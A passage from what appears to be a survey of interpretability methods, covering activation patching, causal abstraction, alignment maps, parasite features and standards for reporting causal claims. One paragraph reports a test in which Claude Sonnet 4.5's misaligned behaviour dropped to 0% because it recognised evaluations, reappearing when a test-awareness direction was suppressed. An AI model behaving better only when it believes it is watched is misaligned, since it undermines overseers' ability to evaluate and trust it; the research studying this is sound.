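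But the patching formula assumes that the remainder has length 1, and that calculation leaves it shorter. Restoring the length brings the output back to 5, which removes the loss entirely, although Wu and colleagues write that it would increase the loss. The supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0), also passes the test once its remainder has length 1. The example therefore shows a different weakness in the test, which can't distinguish good directions from bad ones when there is only one output number, because every direction that can affect the output then leaves the same remainder. The test is more informative for the layer 8 MLP, which writes 768 numbers.

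Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. They reproduced the main results, in which a direction in the MLP reversed 4% of answers and one in the residual stream reversed 70%, but they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They note that the right answer's lead can fall by half without changing behaviour, for example when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair criticism of the metric in general, but GPT-2 small usually gives the right name more than 30 times the probability of the wrong one, and a 46.7% reduction in that lead lowers the ratio to about six. They also object that, for factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer.

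The remaining dispute is mostly about which variables to use. Both groups agree that patching the MLP direction changes the output and that this MLP carries little or no information about name position. Makelov and colleagues are right that the direction doesn't show how GPT-2 small normally does the task, and the random weights are their best evidence. Wu and colleagues are right that calling the effect an illusion requires treating the MLP as a unit. Makelov and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, and that it would be surprising for features to cancel almost exactly in every intervening MLP. On either view, a simple precaution is to patch the whole component as well and to be suspicious if patching part of it has a large effect and patching the whole has none.

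Heads raise the opposite problem, because a layer's heads can together have an effect that none has alone. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction within each layer 8 head separately, none of the directions reversed any answers. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had singled out, together reversed fewer than 20% of answers, while the attention layer's full output reversed about 48%. The two heads could still matter, since a head can reduce the lead without reversing it.

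### Neurons and learned features for the same behaviour

If neurons and learned features divide up the same computation, circuits built from them might still lead to the same explanation. Arora and colleagues found that the two kinds of circuit can be about equally small. On subject-verb agreement, circuits chosen with the usual attribution method needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features. RelP, a different approximation of patching, closed this gap, and about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Part of the supposed advantage of learned features therefore came from the method used to choose the units.

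Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Earlier work on this question in another model had used features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what MLP layers compute. Those features fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. The agreement with the earlier work is encouraging, although choosing the 23 neurons by their descriptions made it more likely.

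Li and Subramani tested how specific circuits in Gemma 2 2B are to a task by comparing the effect of removing a task's own circuit with that of removing another task's. The difference in accuracy was 29.7% of the original accuracy for circuits made of neurons and 28.3% for circuits made of autoencoder features. The two kinds of circuit were therefore about equally task-specific on average, but these averages do not establish that the neurons and features capture the same information.

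The named causes differ more clearly in *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), which also studies indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Restoring head 9.9 alone recovered the whole gap between the corrupted and clean runs (a score of 1.02, where 1 is full recovery). Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder and found features that respond strongly to particular names. Removing such features lowered the right name's lead by 0.7, but the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts with fifteen of them removed at once. Features that responded more selectively to one name tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56).

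On these figures, one head looks almost sufficient for the answer and fifteen name features look almost unnecessary. But besides using different units, the experiments tested different things. Restoring the head tested whether it was sufficient, while removing the features tested whether they were necessary. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations. When Munigety rephrased the prompts, restoring head 9.9 still recovered 0.96 of the gap. The features kept responding to the same names, but their effects on the answer became much weaker.

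## Causal abstraction and the choice of alignment

Researchers can identify which heads, neurons or features matter in a network without knowing what they compute together. To find that out, they can write down a simple algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Causal abstraction compares the effects of interventions as well as outputs, because many different algorithms give the same outputs. If we change a variable in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network, both should give the same answer.

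### When an algorithm describes a network

Both the algorithm and the network are structural causal models, and an alignment connects them. It assigns each of the algorithm's variables a group of activations in the network, with a rule for reading the variable's value from them. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention i on the network,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

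Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this equation alone does not specify where the algorithm's variables are in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, specifies this by assigning each variable its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups. Geiger and colleagues show that three operations produce every constructive abstraction: ignoring some variables, merging others, and merging a variable's values. Replacing LDL and HDL with total cholesterol merges two variables, but the result does not satisfy the equation for heart disease because the same total can carry different risks.

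Trained networks usually spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers redescribe a layer's activations with an alignment map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that computed whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm first compares the objects within each pair. No grouping of neurons fitted that algorithm, but rotating a layer's activations revealed a fit.

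### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might follow either of these algorithms:

- **a + b first:** P = a + b, then output = P + c
- **b + c first:** Q = b + c, then output = a + Q

Their outputs always agree, but an interchange intervention can tell them apart. We run the algorithm on a base input, but give P or Q the value it has on a second input, called the source. With the base input (1, 2, 3), the predictions are:

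| Source input | Output with P from the source | Output with Q from the source |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 2) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| (1, 7, 3) | 8 + 3 = 11 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

Only the first source distinguishes the algorithms. If a researcher used only sources that differ from the base in b, as in the last row, both algorithms would fit equally well no matter how the network adds.

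Now suppose that one layer of the network has two activations, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and that the output is h₁ + h₂. Replacing h₁ with its value on (5, 4, 2) gives 9 + 3 = 12, which matches the first algorithm. No alignment at this layer fits the second algorithm. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical activations, so the same intervention on this layer must give the same output for both. But with Q taken from (5, 4, 2), the second algorithm outputs 7 for the first input and 8 for the second.

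Suppose we add a third activation, h₃ = a, which the output ignores. The first algorithm still fits, but we can now also describe the layer by h₂, h₃ and the mixture m = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which equals b + c. On the base input, m is 5, and on the source (5, 4, 2) it is 6. Setting m to 6 while holding h₂ at 3 and h₃ at 1 makes h₁ equal to 4, so the output is 4 + 3 = 7, which matches the second algorithm's prediction. The same method works for every pair of inputs. Both algorithms are now perfect abstractions of the network under different alignment maps, even though we only added an activation that doesn't affect the output.

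### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right mixture in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Start with k perpendicular directions in the layer's activation space, which form the rows of a matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, which give activations h and h′. Replace the base activations with h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh), which takes its values along the k directions from the source and everything else from the base. Then finish the run.
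4. Make the same interchange in the algorithm and record its answer.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the network more likely to give that answer, leaving the network's own weights alone.
6. Repeat with many pairs, then test the result on pairs not used in training.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of N test pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

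accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [1 if the two outputs match after the interchange, otherwise 0]

The search can test only algorithms that a researcher thinks of and alignment maps of the chosen kind. The source inputs determine which rival algorithms the score can rule out. When numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 10, the two addition algorithms predict the same output for about 7% of pairs, so a random sample distinguishes them easily. A sample of real text might not vary the relevant quantities separately.

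Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers (a, b and c) from 1 to 10 without errors. They searched each layer for 256 dimensions that matched a variable. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c. They suggest that this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes b it can use a but not c.

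An algorithm whose only variable was the total fitted perfectly at every layer. It does not specify the order of addition, so its perfect score is not informative.

### Combining several algorithms

If an algorithm matches the network on 70% of interchange interventions, it might be right for most inputs or misleading about all of them. Pîslar and colleagues deal with this by assigning different inputs to different algorithms. One combined model might add a + b first when a is at most 3, add b + c first when a is between 4 and 6, and otherwise specify only the total.

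To find such a division, the researchers score every pair of inputs under each algorithm. For each algorithm, they then collect as many inputs as they can while keeping the accuracy of interchanges between those inputs above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs and repeat. Any inputs left over go to the trivial algorithm that has only the total. They call the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms the strength of the explanation.

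A second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required at layer 10, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while some combinations covered 75% and one covered 88%. When the required accuracy was 80%, single algorithms covered all the inputs.

Some of this improvement is automatic. The search first keeps the largest group of inputs that any single algorithm could explain, so adding algorithms can't reduce the coverage. The groups are also just lists of inputs, with no rule for predicting which algorithm the network would use on a new kind of input. Still, a combined model separates inputs that a single accuracy figure averages together, and a researcher can then look for a rule.

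### Any network, any algorithm

Rotations are only one kind of alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, provided that each set of activations has exactly one description and vice versa. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

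- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
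- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem covers interchanges of values that actual inputs produce, which are the ones researchers normally use. The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Give every set of activations that can occur at the layer a label, and write the label into every coordinate of the new description. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, so it also determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.
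2. Assign one coordinate to the variable of interest. An interchange on that coordinate produces a description with the source's label in one place and the base's label everywhere else.
3. No input produces this mixture by itself, so the map can send it to any unused activations. The labels are enough to work out the algorithm's answer, so send it to activations that make the network give that answer.

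There are always unused activations to choose from, because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many activations that lead to each answer. In the addition example, the map would send the mixture "Q from (5, 4, 2), the rest from (1, 2, 3)" to any unused activations that make the network output 7. The map has done the addition, so the result is no evidence of how the network adds.

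Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that under loose definitions of computation, physical systems count as implementing almost any program. Philosophers such as David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to have the right causal relations. The theorem gives a trivial result even when that requirement is met.

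Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps, using reversible neural networks. The first task was a yes-or-no version of the comparison between two pairs of objects. With rotations, the fit of the obvious algorithm worsened sharply in the third layer of a small network, which suggests that the intermediate comparisons are easiest to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the fit was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were easiest to find. A non-linear map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

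The second task was to identify indirect objects, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to") or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the trained map must have supplied the ability. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

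The maps sometimes failed. On the comparison task, accuracy for an algorithm that stored the first object stayed at about 50% whichever map the researchers used, probably because the non-linear map was too small. More importantly, accuracy on the second task was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Rival explanations can also arise without unrestricted maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many without using rotations or non-linear maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test candidate explanations exhaustively, in two ways.

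They tested every circuit that could be made by removing neurons and connections from the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every one of its neurons as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Starting from algorithms, they listed 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates and tested two of them against groups of neurons. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

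The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because fewer neurons were available for each gate.

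These counts depend partly on the counting rule and the baseline. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one redundant connection, and removing a neuron is equivalent to zero ablation, so another baseline could give a different count. But neither choice explains how two different algorithms can both align perfectly with the same network.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also ask whether we need a unique explanation at all. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make the same predictions. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but it isn't enough to support the claim that the network computes a + b first, because that claim excludes the alternative.

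### Restricting maps to linear ones

An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store the information they use along directions or in flat subspaces of activation space. The Pythia experiments provide some support for it. As the largest model learned to identify indirect objects, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's, while the most complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start.

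The assumption that causal variables are represented linearly does not hold for every network. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, so no linear map separates the two. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. If such variables exist, a search limited to linear maps would miss them and might reject the right algorithm.

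Linear maps can also make a wrong algorithm appear correct. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map that made Pythia-1B appear to choose a verb's number by its subject's gender, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". The map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the rotated coordinates. It linked two directions that are normally unrelated, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that makes the model prefer singular or plural verbs. An interchange then turned a difference in gender into a movement along the second direction. The researchers call the result a parasite feature and regard the subspace illusion as a special case.

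They prove that such a linear map exists whenever the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough relative to the size of the change needed along the second, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The addition network has the same weakness. A rotation can't stretch one direction relative to another, so an interchange along the direction for b + c produces only two-thirds of the change that the second algorithm predicts. But if h₃ were 10a instead of a, the same method would produce 99.5% of the predicted change, and the b + c algorithm would score 100% after rounding to whole numbers.

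Sutter and colleagues found a parasite feature for a plausible algorithm as well as for the implausible one in which gender determines verb number. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not locate this variable with rotations, but Sutter and colleagues succeeded with a slightly more flexible map, most clearly at layer 20.

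Two checks suggest that this was not the model's own carry variable. First, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, which was not the case for ordinary subject-verb agreement. Second, removing the two dimensions the map found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Nearly half of such sums need a carry, so removing the real variable should have lowered accuracy far more. The researchers acknowledge that backup components might have compensated for some of the loss.

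### Penalising complexity

Another reply is to allow any map but penalize it for complexity. This assumes that a network stores the information it uses in a form that its later layers can read easily, so a map that needs elaborate calculations is probably performing the computation attributed to the network.

The largest Pythia model fits this assumption. A map with eight layers gave a near-perfect alignment at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later. The complexity needed for a near-perfect alignment therefore fell during training, which the accuracy of the eight-layer map alone would not have shown.

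But there is no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers never settled the same problem for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations. One partial solution was to test how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and a similar control is possible for alignment maps. If a map aligns an algorithm equally well with a trained model and with one that has random weights, the alignment is not evidence about what the trained model learned.

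### Requiring the alignment to work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense. They argue that a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, and we explain this by a general ability to compare, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. The map in the proof supports no such prediction, because it relies on a list of answers for known inputs.

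The low accuracy on new names shows that this test can expose a bad map. Some evidence also suggests that good maps pass it. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

The test assumes that the network represents new inputs the same way as old ones and processes them with the same algorithm. If an alignment fails on new names, either the map memorised the old names or the network treats the new ones differently. The combined models for GPT-2 small are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

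Passing the test isn't conclusive either. Sutter and colleagues measured their parasite features on held-out examples, and the b + c alignment in the addition network works for every possible input. We can rule out that alignment by holding h₃ at 0 in every run. The network still adds correctly, and interchanges on h₁ still match the first algorithm. But m is now a + b + c, so taking it from the source (5, 4, 2) gives an output of 11, the source's own total, whereas the second algorithm predicts 7. The alignment fails because it relies on an activation that the network does not use. This intervention is harder to apply in a language model, because a direction that has no role in one task may be essential to another.

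## Standards for choosing and reporting variables and baselines

Holding an unused activation at 0 exposed a false alignment in the addition network, but no general test identifies the right variables or baseline. Several groups have therefore proposed rules for making these choices, or at least for reporting them.

The simplest rule would be for everyone to make the same choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much this would help by varying seven choices involved in finding a circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. All settings came from published code, and the 15,840 combinations were fixed in advance. A set procedure turned circuits into statements of how the model reaches its decisions, of the kind the EU's AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements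 differed. Holding the metric constant, the most influential choice, only lowered the figure to 59.4%. Agreeing on all seven choices would remove the differences, but it wouldn't show that the agreed settings were right.

### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu would let researchers choose for themselves and require them to disclose what their conclusions depend on. A paper would have to:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
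2. name the strategy that supports the claim
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section
4. give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible counterexample for each assumption
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour, patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and the metric measures the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score doesn't establish any of these. For example, the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP changed the output through a dormant route.

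Lin and Liu checked existing papers in two audits:

| | Smaller audit | Larger audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 30 |
| What the coders read | main text | abstract, title, venue, year and type of method |
| Coders | 1 | 2 |
| Papers with a section on assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that use a validation score as causal support | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 or 26, depending on the rule for disagreements |

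The zero in the larger audit is weak evidence. Abstracts rarely mention a section on assumptions, so the coders would probably have found none even if every main text had one. They also agreed on how fully the abstract disclosed assumptions for only 57% of papers, not much better than chance. The smaller audit is more informative because it covered main texts, though Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and six of those papers partly discussed their assumptions.

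An audit that looks for explicitly labeled assumptions can also miss relevant tests. Lin and Liu recorded no test that could have falsified the claims of Wang and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete, without calling completeness an assumption, and reported sets of removed heads for which completeness failed.

Lin and Liu take their model from econometrics, where papers state the assumptions behind a causal estimate early on. Economists still disagree about causes, but they can debate the stated assumptions. One objection is that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate, and Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should reject perfunctory lists. A bigger problem is that the rule covers only causal language. An author could avoid it by writing that head 7 "matters for" the answer, and most readers would still take that as a causal claim.

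### Naming the target and its rivals

Joshi and colleagues want each claim to specify three things. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in logit difference. The intervention class is the set of changes the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart. For example, in the three-equation backup network, two equations for the output fit the results of patching variables one at a time, so both belong to the same equivalence class until joint patching distinguishes them.

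They also sort claims into three levels, following Pearl. Suppose a researcher studies why a chatbot refuses some requests. Finding activations that predict refusal supports a claim of association. Changing those activations and observing more refusals supports a claim about interventions. A counterfactual claim is about one case, for example that the chatbot would have refused instead of giving a particular harmful answer if one activation had been different.

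Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a single activation, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed, and the network's equations determine the effects of that change. Their assessment is fairer for claims about a concept such as honesty, which may not correspond to any one set of activations.

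Joshi and colleagues had language models check how often the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers went beyond the evidence. The main annotator, Claude Opus 4.5, judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. When seven models repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%. Some of the uncertainty comes from words with no settled meaning. The models were instructed to treat "encodes" as indicating a counterfactual claim, the strongest kind, but the researchers' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, the weakest kind. The researchers say the results show unsettled vocabulary and are not a reason to distrust the papers' findings.

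### Certifying an estimate

A researcher who has named the estimand still has to measure it from a limited number of runs. Asiaee writes the target as an average,

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ]

where X is an input from a stated population, I is an intervention from a stated population, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. A certificate is a guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that θ lies within a certain range or above a certain threshold.

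The usual guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice, people check the results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee's intervals remain valid however often the researcher checks, but his simplest formula gives a margin of about 0.11 for 738 runs instead of 0.05. A second method, which produces narrower intervals when scores vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in many of his tests.

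Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee corrects for this oversampling by weighting the runs, so that the estimate still describes the stated population. If one kind of intervention makes up 1% of that population but 20% of the runs, each run of that kind gets a weight of 1/20.

A certificate that two networks agree under intervention can't show that the researcher chose the right population of interventions. Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits and removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer. He then compared the reduced network with the original by replacing the values of a random selection of the remaining neurons, in both networks, with their values on another image. When each neuron had a 10% chance of replacement, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least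 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. Both figures are accurate, and more runs would only make each more precise. To choose between them, a researcher has to decide which interventions matter, because the formula for the certificate assumes that decision has already been made.

A certificate also does not show that a circuit is unique. Asiaee tested five circuits for the indirect object task, with between 3 and 13 heads, and all five earned a certificate for recovering at least 95% of the model's normal behaviour. He describes his method as solving the problem of estimation but not identification, and recommends reporting results for several populations of interventions.

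### Checklists and a logic of inference

For feature attribution, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items:

| Subject | What a paper should report |
|---|---|
| The question | the model and the output explained; what counts as a feature; the baseline |
| The method | the value function; the path or sampling method; which axioms hold; the approximation error |
| The evidence | a check that the result depends on what the model learned; tests of faithfulness and stability; known weaknesses |

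They show that the answers can fit in a paragraph. In one of their examples, a model predicts loan defaults from 14 features, and the baseline is a sample of 1,000 records from the training data. The last item is a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how the method divides credit between them.

The same information helps to explain disagreements. Before concluding that two methods contradict each other, Sarpong and Commey would check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare their value functions and baselines, then measure their approximation errors. One of these checks would resolve many reported disagreements, because the methods were computing different quantities. But researchers using the checklist report only which baseline they used, not why, so they could complete every item truthfully and still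 have chosen a baseline that doesn't suit the question.

Sarpong and Commey leave out research on the internal parts of networks. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a list of criteria for claims about minimal circuits, including tests on new data and stability across random seeds. Its example is an explanation of a toy circuit for the indirect object task. The explanation met most of the criteria, but there was no evidence that the same circuit would emerge with a different seed, or with a different choice of which component to remove when two tied.

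Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or an attention head, as a hypothesis to revisit as evidence accumulates, rather than follow a fixed checklist. Their examples come from both brains and artificial networks. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from the activity of many neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it. An investigator who looked only at the responsive neurons would have missed this.

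Hu and colleagues also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing immediately, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The brief intervention disturbs other circuits that depend on the region, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does. To establish a component's role, they would derive predictions that only one account of that role makes, such as which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

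This describes good research better than a checklist does, but it is harder to enforce. Like Woodward's criteria for variables, the principles rule out some choices but don't determine a single one, and they don't specify when a researcher has revised the unit often enough.

### Judging a choice by its use

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends judging methods by whether they help with a practical task that serves as a measurable proxy for a larger goal. By this standard, a set of variables is good if it lets researchers do something they otherwise could not.

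The main example is an Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. The researchers had to rule out that the intervention had simply disturbed the model in some other way, a difficulty acknowledged in the post, though they did not have to establish that the direction was the model's true variable for "this is a test". Even a practical test therefore needs a baseline for the intervention, such as subtracting a random direction of the same size.

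Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering directions that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Alignment maps that memorise the names in their training data fail in the same way. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, another reply, objects that the post gives no way to tell when a proxy task has stopped tracking the goal.

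In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. The post warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only explicit admissions, and it recommends testing on different kinds of input. Both sides also cite the disappointing result that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features didn't generalise better to new data. Google DeepMind reports that practical tasks revealed this problem after months of work on other measures had not, while Joshi and colleagues argue that a theory of what the training data could identify would have predicted it. The pragmatic side has the better record so far because, as Joshi and colleagues concede, nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts failures in advance.

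### Rewriting "head 7 causes the answer"

Suppose a paper claims that "head 7 causes the answer" on the indirect object task, in an invented model with twelve layers of twelve heads. The claim doesn't even identify the head, since every layer has a head 7. With invented results, a fuller version might be:

> Replacing the output of head 7 in layer 9, at the last token, with its output on a sentence with three other names makes the wrong name outscore the right one on 30% of the prompts that the model otherwise answers correctly (±5 percentage points, 95% confidence). In this test, the rest of the model can respond to the change. If all later heads keep their original outputs, the figure is 45%.

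| Choice | In the rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Variable | the whole output of one head, at the last token |
| Baseline | its output on a random sentence with three other names |
| Held fixed | nothing in one experiment; all later heads in the other |
| Metric | whether the right name outscores the wrong one |

On the prompts where the preferred name changed, the head's output was an actual cause of the model's preference for the right name, so the original claim is true for those prompts. It remains unproven for the others, where a different baseline or a different set of frozen heads might still show that the output was a cause.

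The number of runs needed for a margin of 5 points depends on how the researcher chose the head. If they chose it in advance, 738 runs are enough. If they tested all 144 heads and reported the one with the largest effect, the simplest correction requires 1,732 runs per head. In both cases, the margin is guaranteed only for the templates that supplied the prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a component responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another, so researchers should also name their templates and test the head on some new ones.

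The rewritten claim doesn't specify whether the head raises the score of the right name or lowers the score of the wrong one. Both explanations fit the results, and measuring the two scores separately would distinguish them. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly argues that researchers need matched interventions before assigning a role to a head, even if it matters for behaviour and carries readable information. Following Lin and Liu, the paper making the rewritten claim should also state the assumption that the replacement doesn't activate a dormant route. Researchers could check this by measuring whether later neurons stay within their normal ranges.

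The claim still needs a stated purpose. A baseline of sentences with three other names suits someone who wants to know whether the head carries information about these particular names, but not an engineer who wants to delete the head. Adding the purpose in one more clause would let readers judge whether the baseline was sensible.
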